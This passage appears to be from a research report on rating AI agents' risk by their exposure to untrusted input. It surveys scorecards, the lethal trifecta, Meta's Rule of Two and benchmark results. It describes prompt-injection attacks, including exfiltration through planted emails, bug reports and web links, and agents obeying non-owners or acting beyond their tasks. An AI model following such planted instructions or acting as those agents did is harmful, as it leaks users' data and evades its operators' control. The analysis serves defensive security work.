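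It argues, following security standards for industrial control systems, that threats keep changing while the potential impact of a failure stays constant. This is a good reason not to base a tier on forecasts of attackers' methods, but a weaker reason to ignore exposure. Who can write to a mailbox is a fact about the deployment, and an assessor can look it up as easily as the agent's permissions.

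The Cloud Security Alliance rates an agent that sorts an email inbox and drafts replies as low risk, because the user will probably notice a bad draft. It rates a shop's chatbot that issues refunds and a tool that screens résumés as medium risk. The inbox agent reads text from more strangers than either of them needs to. The low rating is partly justified, because the agent only drafts replies and an attacker can't make it send anything. But the Alliance's reason covers the agent's mistakes, and a user who checks drafts for mistakes may not notice that a malicious message has changed how the agent sorts the inbox.

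*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a formula with three inputs: impact (I, up to 10), autonomy (A, up to 5) and access to tools (T, up to 20). The risk score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

The lowest tier is for scores below 15.2. Suppose an assessor gives the issue-sorting agent an impact of 2, because a mislabelled bug report does little harm, and the maximum for autonomy and tools. The agent scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier even though a stranger can start it and it has every tool. Basing impact on the worst use of those tools would give a much higher score. The formula works only if assessors consider attackers when they score impact, but it includes no prompt to do so.

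Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions about safeguards. Two directly concern hostile input: whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks, and whether anyone has tested it with prompt injection. A third is whether the underlying model has built-in protection. The answers produce a list of measures to consider, not a tier. An agent that only the finance team can write to gets the same advice as a public one with the same safeguards, so a team with limited time couldn't tell from the lists which agent to fix first.

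### Two schemes that start from untrusted input

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team reviews agents. The team asks four questions, starting with what untrusted content the agent reads. If the answer is "nothing", Clinton puts the risk specific to agents near zero and advises moving quickly. The other three questions cover the agent's actions and whose authority it uses, the damage if it goes wrong, and whether the team can see what it does. The team uses the answers to set conditions for approval rather than to calculate a numerical score.

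One of Anthropic's agents helps engineers respond to security incidents. It reads production logs and internal Slack messages, and can post messages and create documents. Clinton's team judged that it read no untrusted content, because both sources were inside the company. But logs of public services often record text that outsiders choose, such as the web addresses they request, and an attacker could put an instruction there. If Anthropic's logs kept such text, the agent was more exposed than the team thought.

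The same agent is also evidence against relying on exposure alone. In November 2025 the team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix before any engineer had arrived. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton counts the episode as a success for the controls. But no outsider had prompted the agent's request, and the team hadn't planned for it. The payroll agent would also pass the first question easily, but a mistake of its own could still leave staff unpaid.

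*AIRQ Introduction*, from the security vendor Adversa AI, includes exposure in a numerical score. It rates products on attack surface, blast radius and defence controls. Attack surface has ten weighted factors, including what users can type (12%) and outside content such as emails and web pages (14%). Raising both factors from 0 to 4, the top of the basic scale, adds about 2.1 points to the attack surface score, which runs to 10. AIRQ also sets a minimum score for an agent that reads untrusted content, can reach private data and can send data out.

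The final score measures how much capability an organisation can afford to adopt, so higher is better:

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

When D is 7 out of 15, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. So two agents with that level of defence and the same blast radius get the same score, even if one reads the open web and the other reads nothing from outside. Exposure makes the score worse only when D is below 7.

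Adversa AI also scores each product in its default configuration, so a mail assistant gets the same score for every customer, including those that accept mail only from known suppliers. A yes-or-no question about exposure would hardly separate the products. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* reports that 98% of the 100 agents it scored combine untrusted input, private data and a way to communicate externally. An organisation that wants to distinguish its agents by exposure needs several levels of exposure, and has to assess the deployment as well as the product.

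### Where the four example agents fall

The table places the four agents under ARC and Stanford's scheme, as if the university ran all of them.

| Agent | Exposure level | ARC tier | Stanford level and category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 1 | 3 | High, internal workflow |
| Issue sorting | 5 | 3 | Probably high, external-facing |
| Website question-answering | 5 | 1 or 2, or 3 if "public-facing" is decisive | Probably moderate, external-facing |
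| CV screening | 4 or 5 | 3 | High, internal workflow |

The payroll agent is in ARC's top tier because it can execute transactions. The worked example for transaction agents suggests Tier 2, but only because it gives them an action authority of 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. ARC's instructions are to score the actual system rather than rely on its type, which works better here. A real payroll agent may also be slightly more exposed than the invented one. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes one in IMDA's framework that also checks expense claims. If employees write those claims, the agent is at level 2.

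The issue-sorting agent reaches Tier 3 because it works without real-time oversight, and the CV-screening agent does so because it handles regulated personal data. The website agent scores 1 on everything except blast radius and perhaps persistence, if it remembers earlier questions in a session. Its tier can therefore range from lowest to highest depending on how an assessor reads one phrase.

Stanford's risk levels are harder to apply to the issue-sorting agent. Stanford's examples are in scope only if they involve administrative, high-risk or health data, and a public code project may hold none of these. If the scheme does apply, the agent would probably be rated high because it can change code without approval. The closest example to the website agent is a customer service chatbot, which Stanford rates as moderate.

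The external-facing category identifies both agents that anyone online can reach and start, which AWS's scopes and NVIDIA's levels did not do. It misses the CV-screening agent, which gets the same result as the payroll agent under both schemes (Tier 3 from ARC and "high, internal workflow" from Stanford), although the two agents' exposure is very different.

An agent's ARC tier can stay the same when its exposure rises, even if the agent is not already in the top tier. For example, an internal mail assistant might only answer employees' questions, remember the current session and read confidential mail. Its highest score would be 2, which puts it in Tier 2. If the company had been blocking all outside mail and began accepting it from anyone, the assistant's exposure would rise from level 2 to level 4, but all twelve scores, and therefore the tier, could stay the same.

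## How do security rules combine exposure with access and action?

Some security engineers work out which properties an agent must have at the same time for text planted by an attacker to cause serious harm, and then forbid that combination. Exposure to untrusted input is one of those properties. Most scorecards instead rate an agent's data, powers and independence separately, so the total doesn't show whether an attacker could use them together.

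### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In his example, an attacker emails someone's assistant, claiming that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The email is untrusted content, and the reset messages in the same inbox are private data. If the assistant can also send mail, it has all three abilities, and the attacker can steal the messages.

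Removing any one ability stops this theft. An assistant that can't send anything may still fall for the email, but the reset messages stay in the inbox.

External communication is easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes web requests, even one that only loads images, can send out stolen data in the address it requests. A link that the user clicks can also carry stolen data. An assistant without a mail tool may therefore still have all three abilities.

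A single tool can also supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, access private projects and publish proposed changes. He lists many commercial products with flaws of this kind and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route for sending data out. But users can now mix tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, so no single vendor controls the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because a determined attacker will find an attack that gets through.

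Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. A hijacked agent can also do damage without revealing any secrets, for example by deleting files or paying a false invoice.

### From Chromium's rule to Meta's

In October 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a broader rule modelled on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lets code have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a programmer's mistake in handling memory can let a malicious file take over the program. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates Chromium's rule to 2019.

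Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that has all three properties. Programmers can rewrite the code in a safer language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or verify cryptographically that the input comes from a company they trust. They can also convert a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels inside a sandbox, since that format is too simple to hide much in. Some older code still breaks the rule. For example, Chrome's network code has no sandbox by default on Windows.

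Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of the following within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A new session begins with a fresh context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

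Agent developers have to give up more to follow the rule than browser programmers do. Chromium replaced a C++ component that reads a common data format with one written in Rust, a safer language, and the browser kept the same function. Nobody can yet rewrite a language model in a language that rules out prompt injection, so developers have to restrict an agent's input, access or actions, which may remove something the user wants.

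### Three ways to stop one email

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If Email-Bot has all three properties, it can carry out these instructions. If it has only two, as the rule permits, the attack fails at a point that depends on which property is missing.

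| Pair | Restriction | Where the attack stops | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| [BC] | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers |
| [AC] | It has no sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment | The spam may hijack the bot, but there is nothing to steal | Help with the real inbox |
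| [AB] | It can send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The bot may write the attacker's message but can't send it | Automatic replies to anyone else |

An email assistant is of little use without access to real mail, so the practical choice is between limiting who can write to Email-Bot and limiting what it can send. A sales team that depends on enquiries from strangers would limit what Email-Bot can send, while someone who corresponds with the same ten people might prefer to limit who can write to it.

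Meta also gives an example agent for each pair. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to its user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. It may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, because an address it built itself could contain those details. A research assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but its browser has no saved logins. An internal coding agent can change live systems, so its developers filter everything it reads by author.

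An agent may also switch pairs during a session. In Meta's example, it starts as [AC] and browses the web without access to internal systems. It then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. The agent is now [AB], because the web pages are still in its context window and a planted instruction in them may be influencing it. The switch must be one-way, because restoring communication would give a possibly hijacked agent both the internal data and a way to send it out. Meta mentions only communication here, but by the rule's definition of [C], the agent must also lose the ability to change the internal systems. Otherwise, the planted instruction could make it delete something.

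Starting a new session also clears out untrusted text, provided the agent carries nothing over. In an annotated copy of Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, a security commentator wonders whether [C] covers changes to an agent's internal state, such as a permanent notepad. If it doesn't, an agent could read a malicious page in one session, save a note about it and act on the note in the next, without either session breaking the rule. Counting such a note as untrusted input would close this gap.

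### Why a sum of scores gives a different answer

The rule is a logical condition. Let A, B and C be true if an agent has the corresponding property during a session, and let S be true if it has reliable supervision. The agent may run if

¬(A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ S.

Either the agent lacks at least one of the three properties, or a person or something reliable checks its work. This in effect creates two risk tiers, and exposure can move an agent to the upper tier only if the agent also has access and the power to act.

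An additive score can rank the same agents differently. Suppose an assessor rates input, access and action from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. The payroll agent reads nothing from strangers but has sensitive data and makes payments, so it gets 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. A sales assistant reads enquiries from people with a confirmed email address, can look up some customers' records and can send replies. It gets a moderate 2 for each, or 6 in total. If the top tier starts at 7, it includes the payroll agent but not the sales assistant, even though only the sales assistant gives a stranger a complete path from planted text to stolen records. The payroll agent may still need strict controls because it could make mistakes, but the total doesn't indicate which agent an outsider can attack.

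Multiplying the scores comes closer to the rule, since 0 × 4 × 4 = 0 and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but it works only if a missing property scores zero. In the Cloud Security Alliance's assessment, which also multiplies its scores, every score is at least 1, so removing an ability never brings the product to zero.

The condition has its own weakness because it ignores degree. It treats an agent that reads messages from a few unvetted contractors like one that reads a public form, and it ignores how many attempts an attacker gets and who can start the agent. Assessors also have to decide where [A] begins. Agents at levels 4 and 5 of the five-level exposure scale clearly have [A], because anyone can write to them. Level 3, where the organisation has checked the outsiders' identity, is debatable. Adversa AI's scorecard combines the two approaches by calculating a graded score and setting a minimum score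 for agents with the full combination.

The Rule of Two concerns what an agent could do in a session, while *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a check based on what the agent has already done. Software outside the agent records each type of action and refuses a new action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading private records and sending an external message. The agent can therefore have both tools and use either one. The paper proves that if every harmful outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome, because the software refuses whichever action in the pair comes second. The guarantee depends on a complete list of pairs, which stays fixed during the session. The software must also handle requests from parallel agents one at a time, or two agents could pass the check at the same time.

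*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) extends the Rule of Two to teams of agents. A team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state, even if each agent complies on its own. Alhindi built a team that pays suppliers' invoices. One agent reads supplier email and has no other tool, another compares invoices with the firm's records, and separate agents approve and make the payments. An instruction hidden in an email can still pass from agent to agent, because each step is an ordinary handover of work.

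Before a team of agents starts running, Alhindi's system fixes which tools and other agents each one can reach, and a small, formally verified operating-system kernel enforces those limits. A developer can therefore check the whole team for dangerous combinations in advance. On the AgentDojo test tasks, the limits cut the success rate of prompt injections from 48% to 7%. However, they can't stop an agent whose job is to approve invoices from approving a false one.

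### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with [A] and [C] can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, private or not. On that reading, an agent without [B] can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, for instance in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

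The reply saves the rule but makes [B] harder to assess. If any system that an attacker could seriously abuse counts as sensitive, an assessor has to think through the possible abuse before deciding whether the agent has [B]. A company email account with no stored messages would count, for example, because a hijacked agent could use it to send fraudulent invoices, but an assessor might miss that risk.

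Smaller harms remain even on the broad reading. Meta's research assistant is an [AC] agent that can fill in forms on any website, so a planted instruction could make it submit junk. Meta states that the rule does not address spam, an agent's own mistakes, or "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

### An inbox is both untrusted and private

The rule is easiest to apply when untrusted text and private data come from different places, but in an inbox they arrive together. The commentator in the annotated copy calls this the big problem and wonders how a system is supposed to tell spam from private mail. A message from a stranger can also be both untrusted and private, such as a patient's first email to a clinic.

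Meta's [BC] version of Email-Bot sorts messages by sender. This helps with obvious spam, but a trusted friend can forward a stranger's message that contains a planted instruction. The same commentator doubts that Meta's internal coding agent could filter its sources by author, since most code changes carry no digital signature. GitHub's integrity filter avoids part of this problem by relying on the account that submitted or endorsed the content.

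For an inbox assistant, it is therefore better to accept [A] and [B] and restrict [C]. This doesn't reduce its exposure, but it limits what an attacker can gain.

### When approval becomes routine

Restricting [C] often means asking a person to approve each action, and people get used to approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

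The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, but a safeguard that catches one dangerous command in seven is hard to call reliable. Meta itself cites a user blindly confirming a warning as an example of how a compliant design can fail.

Meta's wording allows "another reliable means of validation", which need not be a person. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models running with the check. But the attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt them to the current models and the check might succeed.

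Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, accepts that the check is better than constant human approval, but he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any such check could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like a normal part of a project. He prefers to keep dangerous data and tools away from the agent.

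Human approval might also be more useful if people made fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely bad ideas rather than dangerous ones, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

### Useful agents often need all three

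The most practical objection is that people want agents precisely because they can read incoming content, look things up and act on the result. Meta concedes that some "highly sought-after use cases" won't fit the rule, such as background processes, where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Most of the agents that Adversa AI scored combined exposure, access and action.

Developers can often narrow a property instead of removing it. Meta's travel assistant, for example, still uses the web, but only through addresses from trusted sources. The commentator in the annotated copy likes this approach because it limits what the agent can put into a request without removing the tool.

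However, a narrowed [C] counts as a missing [C] only if nothing an attacker controls can widen it again. Anthropic's Claude had a similar limit on the addresses it could open, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

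Another option is to split the work into separate sessions. One session reads strangers' messages and passes a short form with fixed choices to another, which acts. This separation isn't enough for jobs such as replying to a complaint, where the agent that acts needs the stranger's own words.

### OpenAI labels features

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its products, but classifies individual features. In February 2026, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a standard warning label for certain features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. The label marks features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. The most common of these risks is prompt injection, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*.

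OpenAI's main example is network access in Codex. A developer who turns it on sees the label next to an explanation of what changes and when the access is appropriate. The label applies to the feature, whatever the task, so it is the same for a student's game and a bank's payment software. It reflects safeguards as well as exposure. OpenAI will remove it from a feature once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, even if just as many strangers can still write what the feature reads. OpenAI also excludes labelled features from its standard warranties.

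Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that switches off or limits several features at once. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for organisations' accounts, with executives and security teams in mind, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page current in early December 2026, lists what it does:

- Web browsing uses stored copies of pages instead of live ones.
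- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary responses or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, can't access the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files, though it can work on files the user uploads.

In Meta's terms, Lockdown Mode leaves [A] and [B] in place and removes much of [C]. An instruction planted in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode is meant to prevent the outgoing request, which is the last step of a data theft. Willison approves because the limits don't rely on a model that an attacker could fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

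The setting does not affect network access in Codex, although OpenAI gives that access as an example of a feature with elevated risk. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the setting and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which to allow. OpenAI rates any use of an untrusted app as high-risk, along with writing through a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. It rates reading through a trusted app as medium-risk, along with writing where only trusted people can see what changed. A comment on a public code project would therefore be high-risk, while the same text in a small team's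 private folder would be medium-risk. The rating partly depends on who can see the agent's output because stolen data is useful to an attacker only if they can see it.

### Where the four example agents fall

| Agent | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Change or communicate | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | No | Yes | Yes | May run unsupervised |
| Issue sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision or fewer powers |
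| Website question-answering | Yes | No | Only replies to visitors | May run unsupervised |
| CV screening | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Depends on how the organisation uses the ranking |

The payroll agent passes because no stranger can write to it. If the company let it accept new bank details by email from anyone, it would have all three properties and need supervision, although its category under the EU AI Act would stay the same.

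The issue-sorting agent is the clearest violation. It reads reports from strangers, has a credential for the project's code, and can use that credential. Without the credential, the agent could still label issues and reply to them, but a hijacker could do little more than mislabel bugs or post something embarrassing. Alternatively, the agent could keep the credential if a maintainer had to approve every change to the code.

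The question-answering agent passes whether or not the assessor counts its replies as external communication, because it has no private data to reveal and no sensitive system to misuse.

The CV-screening agent is harder to place. It has [A] because applicants write what it reads, and [B] because it handles their personal data. Whether it has [C] depends on whether its ranking changes state. If the agent only shows the ranking to a recruiter, it doesn't change state, and Meta would probably treat a manipulated result as misinformation. If the recruitment software automatically rejects everyone below a certain rank, the agent's output changes the applicants' status, so the agent should count as having [C], even if its own tools are the same in both cases.

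The agent can't drop [A], because it has to read CVs to rank them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the underlying problem judgment manipulation, in which data that an agent must read to make a decision can distort that decision without looking like a command. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output.

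The organisation should therefore treat the ranking as [C] whenever it determines which applicants get human attention, and supervise the agent accordingly. A recruiter who opens only the twenty highest-ranked CVs may spot an undeserving applicant among them, but won't see the qualified person whom a planted line pushed into twenty-first place. A reliable check would also have to include some low-ranked CVs, for example a random sample that the recruiter reads without seeing the agent's ranking.

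## Do attacks and tests show that exposure predicts harm?

Security rules such as Meta's Rule of Two treat untrusted input as a precondition for an outsider's attack. This is true almost by definition, because a stranger who can't get text to an agent can't manipulate it with text. Sorting agents by exposure requires the stronger claim that, among agents with similar powers, those that more strangers can reach come to more harm. Documented attacks show that a stranger's text can do damage through several routes, and tests measure how often a model follows hostile text that has reached it. Neither measures how often hostile text arrives, which is what exposure mainly affects.

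### Attacks by email, bug report, sales record and web page

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, untrusted input reached an agent by different routes. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could be exploited by email. In Willison's example, a GitHub connector exposed the agent to public bug reports. Reco, which sells security software, planted an instruction in a sales record that an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform read. The researcher Ayush Paul used web pages to get personal details out of Claude.

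| Route | Who could write | What started the agent | What it could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (EchoLeak) | Anyone who could email an employee | The employee's question | The company's internal data | Copilot could send the data to an attacker's server |
| Bug report (GitHub connector) | Anyone with a free account | The developer's request | The developer's private projects | The agent could publish private material in a proposed change |
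| Sales record (Agentforce) | Whoever could fill in a lead record | The user's request for a follow-up message | Records of other companies' deals | The agent looked up a deal unrelated to its task |
| Web page (Claude) | Anyone who could publish a page | The user's request | Personal details about the user | Claude disclosed the user's name, home city and employer |

Researchers staged the attack or reported the flaw in all four cases, and none is a record of a real theft. Kim and colleagues describe similar cases as "recent incidents", alongside attackers who use web agents to get into people's bank accounts, and don't separate staged attacks from real ones. The difference is important for judging exposure because a staged attack proves that a path exists from a stranger's text to private data, but not that many strangers have looked for it.

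An insider had to start the agent every time. That puts these agents at level 4 of the five-level exposure scale, though the sales agent would be lower if outsiders couldn't write lead records. The cases therefore can't show whether level 5, where a stranger's message starts the agent by itself, is any worse. *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming study with eleven case studies, comes closer to that situation. Some of its agents obeyed people who didn't own them, which gave those people access they should not have had, and some consumed computing resources without limit. The study's method is good for finding unknown weaknesses, because one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but estimating a rate takes many more.

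Many companies fill lead records from a public contact form, while others let only sales staff enter leads. Reco's result would apply equally to both, because it shows what the agent does with a planted instruction, not how easily a stranger could plant one.

The agent in that test ran on Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models. It had instructions to treat the contents of records only as data and to flag any commands in them, but it followed the planted command anyway. The lookup alone didn't give an outsider anything, so a thief would have needed another step, and Reco has a commercial interest in attacks that work. Still, the case is evidence against lowering an agent's exposure level because of a written instruction.

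All four agents also had access to something worth taking. Researchers have little reason to publish an attack on a public chatbot that has no private data and can't take actions. The cases therefore support the Rule of Two's premise, that exposure is dangerous when combined with access, better than they support the claim that exposure is dangerous by itself.

### Success rates for coding, browsing and graphical interfaces

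AI developers publish more systematic figures in system cards, the test reports that accompany a model's release. The table below draws on four accounts of these cards: VentureBeat on Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, The Decoder on Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan, which appears in two rows, is a security firm that also runs public contests to break AI agents.

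| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards, 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
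| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct prompt injection | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect prompt injection | 3.77% |

Models are getting harder to hijack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's current models belong to the GPT-6 family. The rates in the table may therefore be too high for the newest systems.

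The testers put hostile text in front of the model in every test, so the rates measure how susceptible an agent is once it is attacked, not how likely it is to be attacked. The gap between coding and graphical interfaces therefore doesn't show an effect of exposure, even though a coding agent in a closed environment reads less text from strangers than one that clicks through websites. A payroll agent that no outsider can write to might fail such a test badly and never face an attack in practice.

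The settings also differ in more than exposure. Anthropic gives two reasons why browsing amplifies the risk of prompt injection. Every page, advertisement and script that a browsing agent loads could carry an instruction, and the agent can take many kinds of action, such as filling in forms and downloading files. A comparison between a browser and a coding environment can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of what a hijacker could do.

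No setting was reliably safer, either. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in its coding test, but the newer Opus 4.8 failed in 2.09% of cases in a later one, probably because the attacks were stronger or the environment was less constrained. Opus 5 resisted every attack in browsers, supposedly the harder setting.

Even a perfect test record doesn't rule out future failures. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 will face, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

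Some results also apply to a product rather than a model. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a filter that can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. That is the right test for customers who use Anthropic's own products, but a company that builds an agent without the filter may get a different result from the same model.

### One attempt against many

Repeated attempts helped attackers considerably against Opus 4.6, raising their success rate from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. But the formula for repeated attempts can mislead, because it assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. If that were true here, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed nearly every time in others.

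The two rates after 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that the test had few scenarios. If there were 14, attacks succeeded in three fewer of them with the safeguards. That would be weak evidence of how much the safeguards help in general.

In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness when they repeated identical attacks. They ran each of 1,512 attack cases three times on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, with eleven models. Among the cases that used methods designed specifically for agents, an average of 47.4% succeeded in at least one run and 21.8% in all three. If every case had the same chance of success on each run, the 47.4% figure would imply a chance of about 19% per run, and fewer than 1% of cases would succeed in all three.

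Averaging across models exaggerates this pattern, because weak models fail much more often than strong ones, but it also appears within single models. With GPT-5.4, the safest model in the study, 15.2% of these cases succeeded at least once and 2.1% succeeded every time. If all cases were equally likely to succeed, about 0.02% would have succeeded every time.

An attacker therefore gains less from repeating a message to a public-facing agent than from trying different ones. Published success rates don't always show how unevenly the successes are spread. In browser tests that included Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A low percentage could come from one very weak environment or from a slight weakness in all of them, and an operator whose agent anyone can contact needs to know which.

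### Do some entry routes do more damage than others?

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the routes by which attacks enter an agent. It classifies every attack by its route and, separately, by the harm it aims at. For example, an attack aimed at deleting files can enter through a web page, a user's request or a corrupted add-on. The study tested twelve models on 496 tasks. The agents ran in isolated containers with working tools and invented inboxes, bank accounts and web pages, so an unsafe act had visible consequences inside the container.

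| How the attack enters | Starting position | Tasks | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | An email, web page, file or similar item contains a planted instruction | 181 | 9% |
| The user's messages | The user asks for something harmful | 46 | 35% |
| The user's messages, refined | The attacker rewrites the request after seeing what the agent did | 46 | 42% |
| Memory | The agent's stored notes already contain a harmful rule | 104 | 42% |
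| Several sessions | The user plants something and triggers it later | 77 | 51% |
| Skills | The agent has an add-on with hidden harmful functions | 110 | 62% |

The rates are averages over the twelve models. Emails and web pages led to the fewest unsafe outcomes, even though they are the routes open to the most people. This seems at first to count against classifying agents by exposure.

However, the tasks begin at different points in an attack. In the memory tasks, someone has already altered the agent's notes, and in the skill tasks, the agent already has the corrupted add-on, so the rates don't measure how hard it is to get that far. Kim and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their survey, where an outsider who can only plant text is the most constrained attacker but a highly realistic one, and an attacker inside the agent's own components is the most dangerous but less practical.

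The number of attacks can reverse the ranking. If an agent receives 1,000 hostile emails and 9% of them succeed, there are 90 unsafe outcomes. If it comes across five corrupted skills and 62% of them succeed, there are about three. These quantities are invented, and real email filters would stop many of the messages, but the benchmark can't rule out either situation because it fixes the number of attacks in advance.

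Outsiders can also use skills to attack agents. Li and colleagues took all 110 malicious skills in their benchmark from public collections of real ones, so people are publishing harmful add-ons for strangers' agents to install. The benchmark shows what happens after installation, but not how many agents installed one.

Wording had a large effect as well. The benchmark planted instructions in content that the agent reads, using three standard styles with the same tasks. Two styles produced unsafe outcomes about 5% of the time on average, and the third 17.5%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate ranged from 7% to 39% depending only on the style. Exposure was identical throughout, so a rate for "indirect prompt injection" reflects the attack writer's skill as much as the route.

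Seeing an agent's behaviour helps attackers against some models but not others. When an attacking program refined its requests using feedback from the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 24% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 33% to 20%, perhaps because repeated pressure made the attack more obvious. These results modestly support considering who can see an agent's output when classifying its exposure.

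The benchmark also has 55 tasks without an attacker, in which the user's request is harmless but vague or hard to undo. The published averages imply that roughly 40% of these tasks also ended in an unsafe outcome, and no measure of exposure would predict those failures.

One weakness of the study is that Claude Opus 4.6, which rated the safety of each outcome, was also one of the twelve models tested and had the best overall score. Li and colleagues chose it after a small internal pilot in which its judgements were the most stable and the closest to those of people. *ASEval* used another Claude model, Opus 4.5, as its judge, and a check against human labels on 200 runs found seven disagreements about whether an attack had succeeded.

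### Why the routes change places

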